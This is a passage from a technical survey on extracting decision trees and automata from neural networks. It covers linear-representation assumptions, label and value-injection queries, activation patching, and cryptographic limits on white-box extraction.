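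Getting a tree takes longer. *Properly learning decision trees in almost polynomial time* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives the fastest known method that only runs the network. For trees of size polynomial in $d$, it takes time $d^{O(\log\log d)}$ under the uniform distribution, compared with $d^{O(\log d)}$ for earlier algorithms. It measures how often flipping each input bit changes the output, and considers only the most influential bits for the next test. *Open Problem* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) asks whether polynomial time is possible. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (2026) and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) still rely on the 2021 algorithm or cite it as the state of the art.

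For arbitrary distributions, a fast method probably doesn't exist. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023) proved in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* that finding a tree of the optimal size is NP-hard even with queries, and even if the tree may err on a small constant fraction of inputs. Their proof starts from a graph and a function with one input bit per vertex, which accepts if the bits set to 1 mark exactly the two endpoints of an edge. A tree can compute this function by testing the vertices of a vertex cover, a set that touches every edge, and then looking for the second endpoint. A smaller cover gives a smaller tree, and finding a small cover is NP-hard. The full proof pads the function so that the cover's size has a large effect on the tree's size.

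Anyone who has the graph can write this function down, so white-box access alone does not remove the hardness. Koch and colleagues point out that their theorem still holds if the learner receives a full description of the function and the distribution, even if that description is itself a decision tree. The same researchers showed in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2024) that the problem remains NP-hard if the tree may be any constant factor larger than necessary.

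### The linear representation assumption

Boix-Adserà gets around these limits by assuming something about the network's activations. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the vector of all $m$ activations on input $x$. For a path $S$ that starts at the root of the tree, let $\text{AND}_S(x)$ be 1 if $x$ passes every test on the path and 0 otherwise. If the tree tests bit 3 and then bit 7, one such path is "bit 3 is 1 and bit 7 is 0". The linear representation assumption is that every path from the root, including those that stop before a leaf, has a vector of coefficients $w_S$ with

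$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \text{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x, \qquad \|w_S\| \le \tau$$

A weighted sum of the activations shows whether the input follows that path. Without the limit $\tau$ on the coefficients, a weighted sum might fit almost anything in a network with many activations.

The algorithm tests whether a candidate path meets this condition with a linear probe. It draws random inputs, finds the weighted sum within the limit that best predicts $\text{AND}_S$, and checks whether the squared error is small enough. The search starts with the empty path and adds one test at a time. With 100 input bits there are 200 paths of length one, since each bit can be 0 or 1. The algorithm probes all of them, discards those that fail, extends each remaining path by every possible next test, and probes again.

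This search would be useless if too many false paths passed the probe. Boix-Adserà proved that at most

$$2^{3k+4}\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\varphi(x)\|^2$$

paths of length $k$ can pass. The reason is that $\text{AND}_S$, written as a sum of parities, contains the parity of all $k$ bits on the path. Parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated on uniformly random inputs, and weighted sums with small coefficients cannot reproduce too many uncorrelated functions at once. The bound grows quickly with $k$ but does not depend directly on $d$, whereas the number of possible paths grows roughly as $d^k$.

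In a second phase, the algorithm estimates how strongly each surviving path correlates with the network's output. It then builds the best tree of size $s$ from these paths using dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining solutions to smaller ones.

On uniformly random inputs, the whole procedure takes time polynomial in $d$, $s$, $m$, $1/\varepsilon$, $\tau$ and the size of the activations. For arbitrary distributions, the time also grows polynomially with $2^r$. The table compares this with the other results for trees whose size is polynomial in $d$.

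| The learner has | It must return | Uniform inputs | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| queries | any predictor | polynomial | polynomial |
| queries | a tree of size $s$ | $d^{O(\log\log d)}$ | NP-hard |
| the weights | a tree of size $s$ | nothing faster known in general | NP-hard |
| the weights, under the linear representation assumption | a tree of size $s$ | polynomial | polynomial in $d$ and $2^r$ |

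The depth matters less for uniform inputs because few of them get far down a long path. Cutting the tree off at a depth of about $\log(s/\varepsilon)$ changes the output on only a small fraction of inputs. Under another distribution, most inputs might follow the longest path.

A check for a 30-bit password shows the difference. As a decision tree, it has only 31 leaves but a depth of 30. Rejecting every input is again accurate enough under the uniform distribution. If the password is common, the algorithm has to find the full path, but it trains its probes on uniformly random inputs, and only about one in a billion of these satisfies all 30 tests. On any practical sample, coefficients of zero fit every candidate path of that length perfectly, so probing doesn't distinguish the right path from the others. Boix-Adserà leaves open whether another algorithm could avoid the factor $2^r$.

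### An experiment on random trees

Boix-Adserà tested the algorithm on five-layer residual networks that had learned random trees over 100 input bits. There were five trees at each depth from 2 to 5, and a separate network was trained on each, with 100,000 examples for the shallower trees and a million for depth 5. The search kept a set number of the best paths at each length instead of applying a fixed error threshold. For depths 2 to 4, the table gives the smallest number that recovered all five trees. No number tried did so at depth 5, so the table gives the largest one tried.

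| Depth | Paths kept per length | Probes | Share of all possible paths | Accuracy of the extracted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2,141 | 11% | 100% for all five |
| 3 | 50 | 18,341 | 1.4% | 100% for all five |
| 4 | 200 | 93,519 | 0.15% | 100% for all five |
| 5 | 1,000 | 539,362 | 0.02% | 100% for four, 97% for one |

With only 10 paths kept at depth 5, accuracy fell to between 69% and 81%.

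The search found the right paths among about 2.5 billion candidates, which is good evidence that weighted sums of the activations revealed them. However, this compares the search with trying every path, rather than with the best method that uses only queries. A tree of depth 5 can test at most 31 different bits, and flipping any bit that matters changes the output for at least 1 in 16 random inputs. Flipping each of the 100 bits on 200 random inputs, which takes about 20,000 runs of the network, would almost certainly find all the bits that matter. Only about six million paths use just those 31 bits, few enough for a computer to check without using the activations. The experiment therefore supports the assumption, but the trees are too small to show that access to internals saves work.

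### How much the assumption contributes

The problem remains NP-hard for arbitrary distributions even with full access to the function, so the theorem depends mostly on its assumption. The assumption is, in effect, that the network has already broken the function into the steps of a small tree and that these steps are easy to read. Another network could compute the same function without encoding those steps, and a deliberately obfuscated one might hide them. The theorem does not contradict Koch and colleagues' result, because a network for one of their hard functions need not satisfy the assumption. Their trees also contain long paths, which make $2^r$ very large.

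Boix-Adserà cites much evidence that networks represent some features linearly. Researchers have used weighted sums of activations to recover the sentiment of a text, the truth of a statement and the position on an Othello board. But in each case they knew which feature to look for, and finding some features is a weaker result than finding every path of an unknown tree. There is also a proof for juntas that, after gradient training on one function of $k$ bits, a network can represent any other function of the same bits with coefficients whose size does not grow with $d$. Before training, some of those functions would have needed coefficients as large as $d^{\Omega(k)}$.

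In practice, the assumption will hold only approximately. Boix-Adserà defines an approximate version, which allows the weighted sum a small average squared error, and states that the guarantee could be extended to it. But the error has to shrink as paths get longer. A random input satisfies a path of length $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, so always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of only $2^{-k}$. The probe's tolerance must be lower than that, and the algorithm sets it at $2^{-k-3}$. A path whose best weighted sum has a squared error of 0.01 will almost certainly pass if its length is 3, where the tolerance is about 0.016, but fail if its length is 5, where the tolerance is about 0.004. When a path fails, the search also misses every longer path that begins with it.

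*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) is the most direct follow-up. They study graph algorithms in which each vertex holds one bit and repeatedly updates it using a small decision tree. One such algorithm checks whether one vertex can reach another by spreading the label "reachable" from neighbour to neighbour. Le and Weber proved that one can distill a network that has learned such an algorithm into a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph.

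Their assumption is harder to justify than the original one. For each path in the update rule, a weighted sum of activations must give the result of running the whole algorithm with only that path as its rule. There is no obvious reason why a network that computes the real algorithm would also compute these single-path versions. The running time also grows exponentially with the number of vertices, so Le and Weber call the method efficient only for graphs of a fixed size, with few rounds and shallow rules.

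The experiments used graphs with six vertices and six rounds of updates. For rules of depth 2, the network was 100% accurate, but the extracted algorithm was only about 75% accurate, even when the search probed every possible path. The loss must therefore have come from how the procedure ranked or combined the paths. For depth 3, the extracted algorithm was about 90% accurate. For depths 4 and 5, the network was 88% and 79% accurate, and the extracted algorithm was between 63% and 69% accurate.

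The probes did not clearly confirm the assumption either. Without a limit on the coefficients, the average test error was 0.21 for depth 2 and 0.33 for depth 3. If these are squared errors on features with values 0 and 1, always guessing one half would give an error of 0.25. With a strict limit on the coefficients, the errors rose to 1.9 and 1.3. Setting all coefficients to zero would satisfy the limit and give an error of at most 1 on the same scale, so the fitting procedure may have failed, and these numbers are weak evidence about what the activations contain.

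### From trees to automata

No one seems to have proved a comparable theorem for automata. Le and Weber's result may be the closest, because a DFA also applies one update rule repeatedly. But their algorithms run for a fixed number of rounds on a graph of fixed size, while a DFA must handle strings of any length.

Converting the extracted trees into automata doesn't help in general, because the automaton can be far larger than the tree. Take a function that reads 32 data bits followed by a 5-bit address, and returns the data bit at that address. A tree can test the address first and then the one relevant data bit, so it needs only 64 leaves. A DFA has to read the data first, so it needs a different state for every possible data string, which takes more than four billion states. Converting automata into trees can increase the size just as badly. The parity machine has two states, but a tree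 for the parity of 37 bits needs $2^{37}$ leaves.

Such a theorem may also be less useful for automata. Koch and colleagues' result implies that shrinking a decision tree to its smallest size is NP-hard. Shrinking a DFA takes polynomial time, because an algorithm can find and merge all equivalent states. This is partly why L* can return a smallest DFA while query learners have difficulty returning a smallest tree. A theorem about internals would be most useful where L* has no good guarantee, such as for networks that agree with a small DFA on most but not all strings, or networks that represent an intersection of many DFAs.

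A natural assumption for automata would be that, for each state, a weighted sum of the hidden vector's entries equals 1 when the prefix leads to that state and 0 otherwise. Boix-Adserà's search would not carry over directly. It can list candidate paths in advance because each is a combination of input bits, whereas the prefixes that lead to a given state depend on the transitions, which the extractor is trying to find.

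*Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines* (2025) proves that, for any minimal DFA with $n$ states and any maximum string length, some feedforward network maps prefixes that reach the same state to the same hidden vector and keeps the vectors for different states a minimum distance apart. About $\log n$ numbers per vector are enough. Such a network can be constructed, but training may produce quite different ones.

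Recent extraction methods do not close the gap. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts finite-state machines by grouping similar hidden vectors, but its proofs concern the extracted machine and apply to the original network only under further conditions. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) does not use the network's internals. An earlier version of its method searched internal states for counterexamples, but the new one uses random samples, with sample sizes from Angluin's formula, so that it can offer a statistical guarantee for any model that accepts or rejects inputs.

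Reading hidden states can guarantee that an extracted automaton agrees with the network on every string. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds an automaton from a recurrent network by following every symbol from every hidden vector it has found, and treating vectors it cannot distinguish as one state. The guarantee holds if the merged vectors are exactly equal and the process stops finding new ones, because the next vector depends only on the current vector and the next symbol. Random checks on the network's outputs cannot provide this guarantee. The process must eventually stop, since a computer stores each activation with finite precision. But a vector of 50 numbers with 32 bits each has $2^{1600}$ possible values, so stopping within a reasonable time depends on the network returning to the same few vectors. If the merged vectors are only close together, the guarantee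 fails, since they may become further apart as the network reads more symbols.

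## Reading and setting internal states as additional queries

### Learning when every state has a name

The simplest model of a learner that reads hidden states is the label query of Angluin and colleagues, which returns the output for a string together with the label that a teacher has given to the state the string reaches. If all states share one label, this is just a membership query. If each state has its own label, the learner can map the whole automaton by breadth-first search:

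1. Query the empty string and record the label of the starting state.
2. Take the string that first reached a recorded label, add each symbol of the alphabet to it in turn, and query the results.
3. Record any new labels, and repeat step 2 for each of them until no new ones appear.

The search takes one query for the starting state and one for each combination of a state and a symbol. For $n$ states and $k$ symbols, that is at most

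$$1 + nk$$

queries. The learner has then observed every transition, so the automaton is exactly right and there is no need for an equivalence query. Dediu (2015), in *Learning Automata with Help*, proves that L* achieves the same bound when it can see such labels.

The automaton for a 30-bit password has 32 states and two symbols, so 65 label queries are enough, compared with about a billion membership queries. For 60 bits, the number of label queries rises only to 125. Labels also help a learner that already has equivalence queries. In Dediu's experiments on the automaton that accepts only 111, L* needed 44 membership queries and three equivalence queries, while 11 label queries alone were enough.

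State labels save queries when the learner has to decide whether two prefixes reach the same state. Suppose the password starts with 1. The network rejects both 0 and 1, and it rejects almost every continuation of them. Only the continuation that completes the password shows that the two prefixes lead to different states. With labels, the learner sees the difference as soon as it has queried both prefixes.

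### Random examples with visible states

State names are so informative that a learner may not even need to choose its strings. Suppose it receives random strings and sees the output and the state's name after every symbol. It can simply write down each transition it observes. Its automaton can then go wrong only on a string that uses a transition missing from the table. If a random string uses transition $t$ with probability $p_t$, the expected error after $m$ strings is at most

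$$\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)^m \le \frac{nk}{e\,m}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. For 32 states and two symbols, 2,355 strings bring the expected error below 1%, whatever distribution they come from.

Seeing the state names removes the obstacle that Kearns and Valiant found. The eavesdropper in their proof can label her own examples, but she can't add the state names because the decrypting automaton's transitions depend on the secret exponent. Someone who sees the names can tabulate those transitions and use them to decrypt. Finding a small DFA that fits the examples is NP-hard, but the learner can avoid that problem by copying the automaton it sees and then merging equivalent states in polynomial time.

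### Fewer labels than states

A counting argument limits how much any labelling can help. Consider automata with $n$ states in a ring, one of them accepting, where the symbol 0 moves to the next state and the symbol 1 jumps from each state to an arbitrary one. There are $n^n$ ways to choose the jumps, and each gives a different language. With $|L|$ labels, a query has at most $2|L|$ possible answers, so in the worst case the learner needs at least

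$$\frac{n \log_2 n}{\log_2(2|L|)}$$

queries. For 32 states, this is 160 queries without useful labels and 27 with 32 labels. Breadth-first search, with its 65 queries, is therefore within a factor of about 2.4 of the best possible for automata of this size.

A helpful teacher can also use fewer labels than states. Two states may share a label if reading one more symbol leads to states with different outputs or labels. Dediu proved that a version of L* that always looks one symbol ahead can then learn the automaton with $nk^2 + k + 1$ label queries and no counterexamples. One of Dediu's examples has six states but needs only three labels and 27 queries.

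Dediu also ran this method on randomly generated automata over a two-letter alphabet, with 11 automata of each size. For 20 states, ordinary L* used between 215 and 854 membership queries (331 on average) and five to nine equivalence queries. The version with labels always used 83 queries. This fourfold reduction is useful but much smaller than the reduction on the password.

Random automata are easier to learn because short continuations usually distinguish their states. *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* reports that in practical applications, continuations of one or two symbols are often enough to separate every pair of states, and it presents an algorithm that learns such machines from outputs alone, without equivalence queries. In the password automaton, however, the only continuation that separates the starting state from the dead state is the 30-bit password. How much hidden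 states help therefore depends on whether trained networks resemble the password automaton or the machines found in these applications.

Angluin and colleagues also considered labels that the teacher assigns at random. Two states may then share a label by chance, but this rarely happens if there are enough labels. Among 32 states there are 496 pairs, so with 50,000 possible labels the chance that some pair shares a label is below 1%, and breadth-first search works as before.

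Even a hidden state that revealed only one random bit for each state of the automaton would nearly always be enough to find a 30-bit password. Any string of 31 bits leads to the dead state, so one query gives the learner that state's bit. The learner then extends the known part of the password, trying all continuations of one bit, then of two bits, and so on, until it reaches a state with a different bit. That continuation must be right, because every wrong one leads to the dead state. Each state on the correct path has an even chance of having a different bit from the dead state, so the learner seldom has to look more than five or six bits ahead. The whole search usually takes a few hundred queries at most.

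### Unfolding

All this assumes that prefixes which behave the same way lead to states with the same label. They may not if the teacher can unfold the automaton before labelling it. A cooperative teacher can then make separate copies of the states that the strings 0, 00, 000 and so on reach, and use the copies' labels to encode a description of the automaton. A table of 64 transitions at five bits each, plus 32 bits for the accepting states, takes 352 bits. A learner who knows the code can read it with 352 queries, even if there are only two labels.

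Dediu remarks that no clear line separates this kind of help from doing the learner's work for it. In any case, training doesn't reward a network for writing out its own transition table. If a trained network holds several versions of the same state, the extra copies are more likely to hinder the learner than help it.

Suppose a network stores its whole input and compares it with the password only at the end. Every prefix of up to 30 bits now has its own hidden state, which makes $2^{31} - 1$ states, or about 2.1 billion. The smallest DFA with the same behaviour still has 32. Labels don't help here, because each state could be labelled with the prefix that leads to it, and a label query would then return only the output and the string the learner had just submitted. The lower bound for membership queries applies again, and the learner needs $2^{30} - 1$ queries in the worst case.

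Milder unfolding does much less harm. With ten copies of each of the 32 states, breadth-first search takes 641 queries, and the learner can merge the copies afterwards. Unfolding becomes a serious problem when the number of copies grows exponentially with input length.

A very large number of states is also less of a problem if the learner can read parts of the hidden state separately. For example, an intersection of 30 automata with 92 states each can check whether a 30-bit string is written twice. If a separate group of activations showed the state of each automaton, and the learner could find these groups, it could search for each automaton separately, using 185 queries per automaton and 5,550 in total. Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem about intersections would then be no obstacle.

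Splitting the state into parts does not help with the network that stores its input, though, because the stored bits are a copy of the string and do not depend on the password.

### From vectors to labels

For a real network, the labels depend on a rule for which vectors count as the same state. If the rule is too strict, tiny numerical differences create new labels and the search may never finish. This is the unfolding problem again, but caused by the learner. A rule that is too loose is more dangerous because it may merge different states and still produce a tidy automaton.

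Suppose the vector after the first seven correct bits of a password lies close to the vector for the dead state, and the learner merges the two. The search then ends with a small automaton that rejects everything. The learner doesn't detect the error, because breadth-first search makes no equivalence queries. It could check the merge by trying different endings, but only one of the $2^{23}$ (about eight million) 23-bit endings would reveal the mistake.

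A weakness in the case for label queries is that labels are hardest to check where they save the most work. In the password example, short continuations don't separate the states, so the learner has to rely on its rule for comparing vectors. When short continuations do separate the states, the learner can easily check its labels, but it could also have managed without them. A linear probe could learn a comparison rule from examples, but only if someone had already sorted the examples by state.

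### Experiments inside a circuit

A learner that can set activations can also recover the password from the network that stores its input. Suppose the final comparison computes one signal per bit, which is 1 if the stored bit matches the password, and the network accepts if all 30 signals are 1. The learner can force 29 of these signals to 1 and set the remaining input bit to 0. If the network accepts, that bit of the password is 0, and otherwise it is 1. Repeating this for each bit recovers the password in 30 queries. If the learner could also read the signals, it would need only one run.

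Value injection queries generalize this experiment. *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006) introduced a model in which the circuit has no loops and each experiment either fixes a wire's value or leaves the wire free, for every wire in the circuit. A fixed wire keeps its value regardless of its gate, while a free wire takes the value its gate computes from its inputs. The learner sees only the value of the output wire.

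The table shows three experiments on a circuit for the two-bit password 10, with input wires $x_1$ and $x_2$ and match signals $m_1$ and $m_2$.

| Fixed wires | Free wires | Output | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ | $m_1$, $m_2$ | 0 | the password is not 11 |
| $x_1 = 1$, $m_2 = 1$ | $x_2$, $m_1$ | 1 | the first bit is 1 |
| $x_2 = 0$, $m_1 = 1$ | $x_1$, $m_2$ | 1 | the second bit is 0 |

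The top row is an ordinary membership query. The conclusions in the other two rows depend on knowing what the match signals do. In the general model, the learner starts with only a list of the wires and the name of the output wire, and has to discover the connections and the gates.

The model also requires the learner's circuit to give the same output as the target in every possible experiment, including those that force internal wires to values no input would produce. A circuit that meets this requirement may still be wired differently from the target. Angluin and colleagues mention three circuits with different connections that no experiment can tell apart.

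### Why shallow circuits become learnable

*Learning a circuit by injecting values* proves that any circuit of logarithmic depth whose gates have a bounded number of inputs can be learned in polynomial time. Depth is the length of the longest path from a wire to the output, and it is logarithmic if it grows only with the logarithm of the number of wires.

For each wire, the learner can start with every possible gate and eliminate the wrong ones. A candidate gate is a choice of input wires and a function of them, so with 1,000 wires and two inputs per gate, there are about eight million candidates per wire. To test a candidate, the learner fixes the candidate's inputs and leaves the wire itself free, then repeats the experiment with the wire set to the value the candidate predicts. If the outputs differ, the candidate is wrong. A candidate that survives every relevant experiment is safe to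 use, even if it is not the gate in the original circuit.

The difficulty is finding experiments in which a wrong value on the wire affects the output. Test paths help with this. A test path is a chain of free wires from that wire to the output, with fixed values on the side wires, which are all the other wires that feed into the chain. Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, in *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths* (2009), compare a test path to a microscope for viewing the effects of different values on a single wire.

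In a circuit without randomness, if two values of a wire ever lead to different outputs, some test path will show it. Starting from any experiment in which changing the wire's value changes the output, one can fix further wires one by one as long as the change still reaches the output. When no more can be fixed, the remaining free wires form a single chain, which is a test path.

With $s$ possible values per wire and $k$ inputs per gate, a path of length $d$ has at most $d(k-1)$ side wires, which can take

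$$s^{d(k-1)}$$

combinations of values. For two values, two inputs per gate and a depth of 10, that is 1,024 combinations. For a depth of 100, it is about $10^{30}$. If the depth grows only logarithmically, the number of combinations grows polynomially, and the learner can cover them all.

Any Boolean formula of polynomial size has an equivalent circuit of logarithmic depth, so these circuits can compute the same functions as the formulas that Angluin and Kharitonov proved hard to learn with membership queries. In their proof, someone without the secret key has to answer the learner's queries. That person can answer queries about ordinary inputs, but nobody could work out the effect of forcing an internal wire of a decryption circuit to 1 without having the circuit. A learner that can make such queries can examine the decryption one gate at a time.

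The 2006 paper proves a similar result for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where each gate may have any number of inputs.

### Deep circuits and threshold gates

Without limits on depth and gate type, value injection is not enough. *Learning a circuit by injecting values* gives three negative results:

- Circuits of AND and OR gates require exponentially many experiments if both the depth and the number of inputs per gate are unlimited.
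- If each gate has only two inputs but the depth is unlimited, learning such circuits is NP-hard.
- Learning is also NP-hard for circuits of bounded depth in which gates may have any number of inputs, if threshold gates are allowed alongside AND and OR gates.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The third result holds even if the circuit contains at most one threshold gate and that gate's threshold is two. This matters for neural networks because an artificial neuron works much like a threshold gate with weighted inputs.

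Angluin and colleagues construct a circuit that makes a signal's value hard to learn. Its wires can take many values, one for each vertex of a graph. Some wires select $c$ vertices, and a chain of gates checks every pair of them, which takes 190 gates when $c = 20$. Each gate passes the signal along if its two vertices are connected and otherwise replaces it with a standard value. The original signal reaches the output only if the $c$ vertices form a clique, meaning that they are all connected to one another. To learn the signal's value, the learner has to find such a clique, which researchers believe takes far too long in general.

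A learner that could read the first wire of this chain would see the value immediately. The hardness therefore comes from being unable to read internal wires. Someone with a network's weights can read its internal states, so this result and the other negative results for value injection may not apply to them.

Equivalence queries remove most of these limits. A counterexample is an experiment on which the proposed circuit and the target differ, so it gives the learner a combination of side-wire values that it might never have found alone. *Learning a circuit by injecting values* proves that, with both kinds of query, circuits of any depth can be learned in polynomial time if the number of inputs per gate is bounded. The same holds for circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates without any bound on inputs.

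Both classes are therefore PAC-learnable by a learner that can run experiments, since random checks can replace the equivalence queries. Circuits with two inputs per gate can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a fixed length, including decryption, so the cryptographic obstacles to approximate learning disappear for a learner that can set internal wires. However, the learner produces another circuit, which still has to be converted into an automaton.

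### Circuits with real values

Activations are real numbers, so a model of circuits with two values per wire leaves out a good deal. The extension to many values runs into the clique problem, and Angluin and colleagues avoid it by restricting the wiring instead of the depth. A connection from one wire to another is a shortcut if there is also a longer route between them. For circuits without shortcuts, their algorithm needs a number of experiments of order

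$$n^{2k+1}s^{2k+2}$$

where $n$ is the number of wires. The depth can be anything.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. Once it has a test path for one wire, it finds the inputs of that wire and extends the path to each of them. Shortcuts cause a problem because an input of the wire might also be a side wire further along the path. The algorithm would then have to both hold that input fixed to keep the path isolated and vary it to study the wire. A more general version allows a limited number of shortcuts but has a larger exponent.

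Wires in analog circuits can carry any value between 0 and 1, so the learner rounds the values to a fine grid. This requires each gate's output to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its inputs. Errors still build up along a path. If each gate can double an error, 100 gates in a row can multiply it by about $10^{30}$. The theorem therefore requires logarithmic depth. It also requires a bounded number of inputs per gate and few shortcuts. Under those conditions, the learner can find a circuit whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of the target's in every experiment, in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

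### Activation patching

In interpretability research, the closest counterpart to value injection is activation patching. A researcher runs a network on one input, overwrites some of its activations with values recorded on another input, and observes how the output changes. The researcher can also hold other activations fixed to isolate a single route through the network, much as a test path does.

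The two situations differ most in what the experimenter already knows. The value injection learner must discover the circuit, whereas a researcher with the weights already has the complete wiring and can read every activation. *Efficiently Learning the Topology and Behavior of a Networked Dynamical System* (Rosenkrantz, 2022) also treats the wiring as unknown, and shows that polynomially many queries are enough to learn it for several classes of Boolean systems. The value injection theorems also show that interventions can overcome cryptographic obstacles to prediction, but the owner of a network does not face those obstacles.

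In a recurrent network, some patches provide no new information, because the hidden vector after a prefix determines everything the network does next. If the researcher replaces the whole vector after 10 with the one recorded after 11, and then lets the network read 11, the output is the same as a membership query on 1111 would have given. This equivalence does not hold in a transformer, because later positions can still use the activations at earlier positions, which the patch has left unchanged.

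Replacing only part of a vector is more informative. Suppose a parity network has 50 activations, and swapping the first ten between an even prefix and an odd one always reverses the final answer, while swapping the other 40 never affects it. The researcher then has good reason to compare only the first ten when deciding which vectors represent the same state. Differences among the other 40 might have made one state look like many, so partial patching can undo some kinds of unfolding. It doesn't help with the network that stores its input and compares it at the end, because each stored bit can affect the answer.

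The running times in the theorems do not carry over to real networks either. For 1,000 wires with two values each and two inputs per gate, the formula for circuits without shortcuts gives about $6 \times 10^{16}$ experiments. The number of inputs appears in the exponent, so for a neuron with 100 inputs, which is quite plausible, the formula gives more than $10^{600}$. A plain layered network has no shortcuts, but in a transformer each layer adds its result to a running total that all later layers read. Almost every early activation therefore has both short and long routes to later ones, and these algorithms handle such wiring worst.

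The choice of which values to insert also matters. The theory treats all experiments alike, but an automaton has to match the network only on actual strings. Setting activations to a combination that no string produces may reveal behaviour irrelevant to the automaton. Using recorded values reduces this risk, but mixing values from two different inputs may still create a combination that no string produces.

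Testing one route at a time can also miss effects that depend on several routes together. Angluin and colleagues proved that this can happen in circuits with random gates if wires can take more than two values. Suppose one wire carries two bits, a random bit $r$ and the sum of $r$ and a message bit, where $1 + 1$ counts as 0. Of two further wires, one passes on $r$ and the other passes on the sum. The output gate adds them, which cancels $r$ and leaves the message. If the experimenter fixes either of these two wires, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is. Every test path therefore shows no effect from the message, even though the message determines the output when both wires are free.

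A trained network usually has no random gates, so the guarantee for test paths applies in principle. But the guarantee depends on trying all the relevant values of the side wires, and a researcher who tries only a few could miss this kind of joint effect. For circuits with random gates, Angluin and colleagues introduced function injection queries, which transform the value on a wire instead of replacing it with a constant. A comparable edit to a neural network would reverse the sign of an activation, so that its information can still reach the output in altered form.

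## Proofs that extraction can stay hard with the weights in hand

### A password stored as a hash

A learner that can set activations needs only 30 queries to recover a 30-bit password from a network that compares its stored input with the password bit by bit. A small change to the network defeats this method. Let $F$ be a one-way permutation, a function that maps the $n$-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The network stores

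$$z = F(w)$$

instead of the password $w$, and accepts an $n$-bit string $x$ only if $F(x) = z$. Websites protect login passwords in a similar way, so that a thief who copies the password file still doesn't know the passwords.

Since $F$ is one-to-one, the network accepts only $w$, and the smallest DFA with the same behaviour is the password automaton with its $n+2$ states. Anyone who has this DFA, or a larger one for the same language with polynomially many states, can read off $w$ by following transitions from the start state to an accepting state. An efficient exact extractor would therefore give an efficient way to invert $F$, because one could build the network from $z$, extract an automaton and read the password from it. If one-way permutations exist, no efficient extractor can be exact for every network, even with all the weights.

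RSA gives a small example. Let $F(x)$ be the remainder of $x^3$ after division by 33, and suppose the network reads a number $x$ from 0 to 32 in binary and accepts it if $F(x)$ equals a stored value. If the stored value is 31, the network accepts only 4, which encrypts to 31. The weights contain 3, 33 and 31, but not 4, so the extractor has to decrypt 31 to write down the automaton. It can do this by trying all 33 candidates, but for a modulus hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical method that doesn't use the secret key.

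Reading the hidden states doesn't help the learner. On an input $x$, they contain the bits of $x$, the intermediate steps of computing $F(x)$, and the result of comparing $F(x)$ with $z$. Only the result of that comparison depends on the password. Setting activations doesn't help either. If the learner forces all but one of the comparison signals to 1, it learns one bit of $z$, which it could already read in the weights. It can also make the network accept by overwriting $F(x)$ with $z$, but this doesn't show which input produces $z$.

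As with all such proofs, the hardness appears only as $n$ grows. A computer can quickly try every 30-bit password, but trying every 128-bit one at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

Approximate extraction remains easy for these networks, whatever the distribution of strings. To get an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the extractor runs the network on 300 strings drawn from the distribution. If the network accepts one of them, that string is the password, and the extractor writes down the exact automaton. Otherwise it returns the automaton that rejects everything, whose error exceeds 1% only if the password makes up more than 1% of the distribution and the sample missed it.

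Examples like the hashed password can make exact extraction hard but not approximate extraction, because L* with random checks works for any network that agrees with a small DFA on every string. But exactness can matter a great deal, since the one string the approximation gets wrong may be the one an inspector most wants to find.

### What a program's code reveals

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same job but its code is unintelligible. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) asked whether every program can be turned into a "virtual black box", a version whose code lets one efficiently compute only what one could also efficiently compute by running it on chosen inputs. If this were always possible, a network could be rewritten so that a white-box learner had no advantage.

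"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" proved that some programs can't be obfuscated, meaning that any version of their code reveals more than queries would. The core of the proof uses two programs built around secret strings $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Program $C$ returns $\beta$ on the input $\alpha$ and a string of zeros on every other input. Program $D$ takes another program as its input, runs it on $\alpha$, and accepts if the result is $\beta$. Someone who has the code of both can feed $C$'s code into $D$ and see it accept. Someone who can only make queries will almost never find $\alpha$, or write a program that returns $\beta$ on it, and so can't distinguish $C$ from a program that always returns zeros.

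Barak and colleagues then combine the two into one program. For circuits, the obfuscated code may be too long for the circuit to read as an input, so they use an encryption scheme that lets the attacker run the code on an encrypted copy of $\alpha$. Assuming that one-way functions exist, they obtain a family of functions for which an attacker can efficiently reconstruct the original source code from any program that computes the function, but can learn practically nothing about that code from queries alone.

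Under further standard assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the result also holds for constant-depth threshold circuits, which are close relatives of shallow neural networks. So for some functions, having the weights is a large advantage however the network represents its computation, and this doesn't require an assumption like Boix-Adserà's about linear representation. However, the reconstruction uses the code as input to another computation and doesn't interpret activations. Barak and colleagues call the counterexample "somewhat contrived".

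The known results for automata mostly favor obfuscation. In *Positive Results and Techniques* (2004), Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai noted that the impossibility proofs do not rule out obfuscating finite automata. In *Obfuscating Finite Automata* (2020), Galbraith and Zobernig constructed a virtual black-box obfuscator for "evasive" DFAs, which Zobernig describes as DFAs that cannot be learned from queries. One application is a program that searches a text for a secret pattern without revealing the pattern.

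Password checkers are the simplest case, and how much they hide depends on the choice of $F$. A one-way $F$ protects the password as a whole but may expose parts of it. For example, a function that copies the first bit and applies a one-way permutation to the rest is still one-way. *On Obfuscating Point Functions* (Wee, 2005) constructs a checker without this weakness. If someone can answer a yes-or-no question about the password from the checker's code, they could answer it almost as well from queries alone, given a limited amount of outside help.

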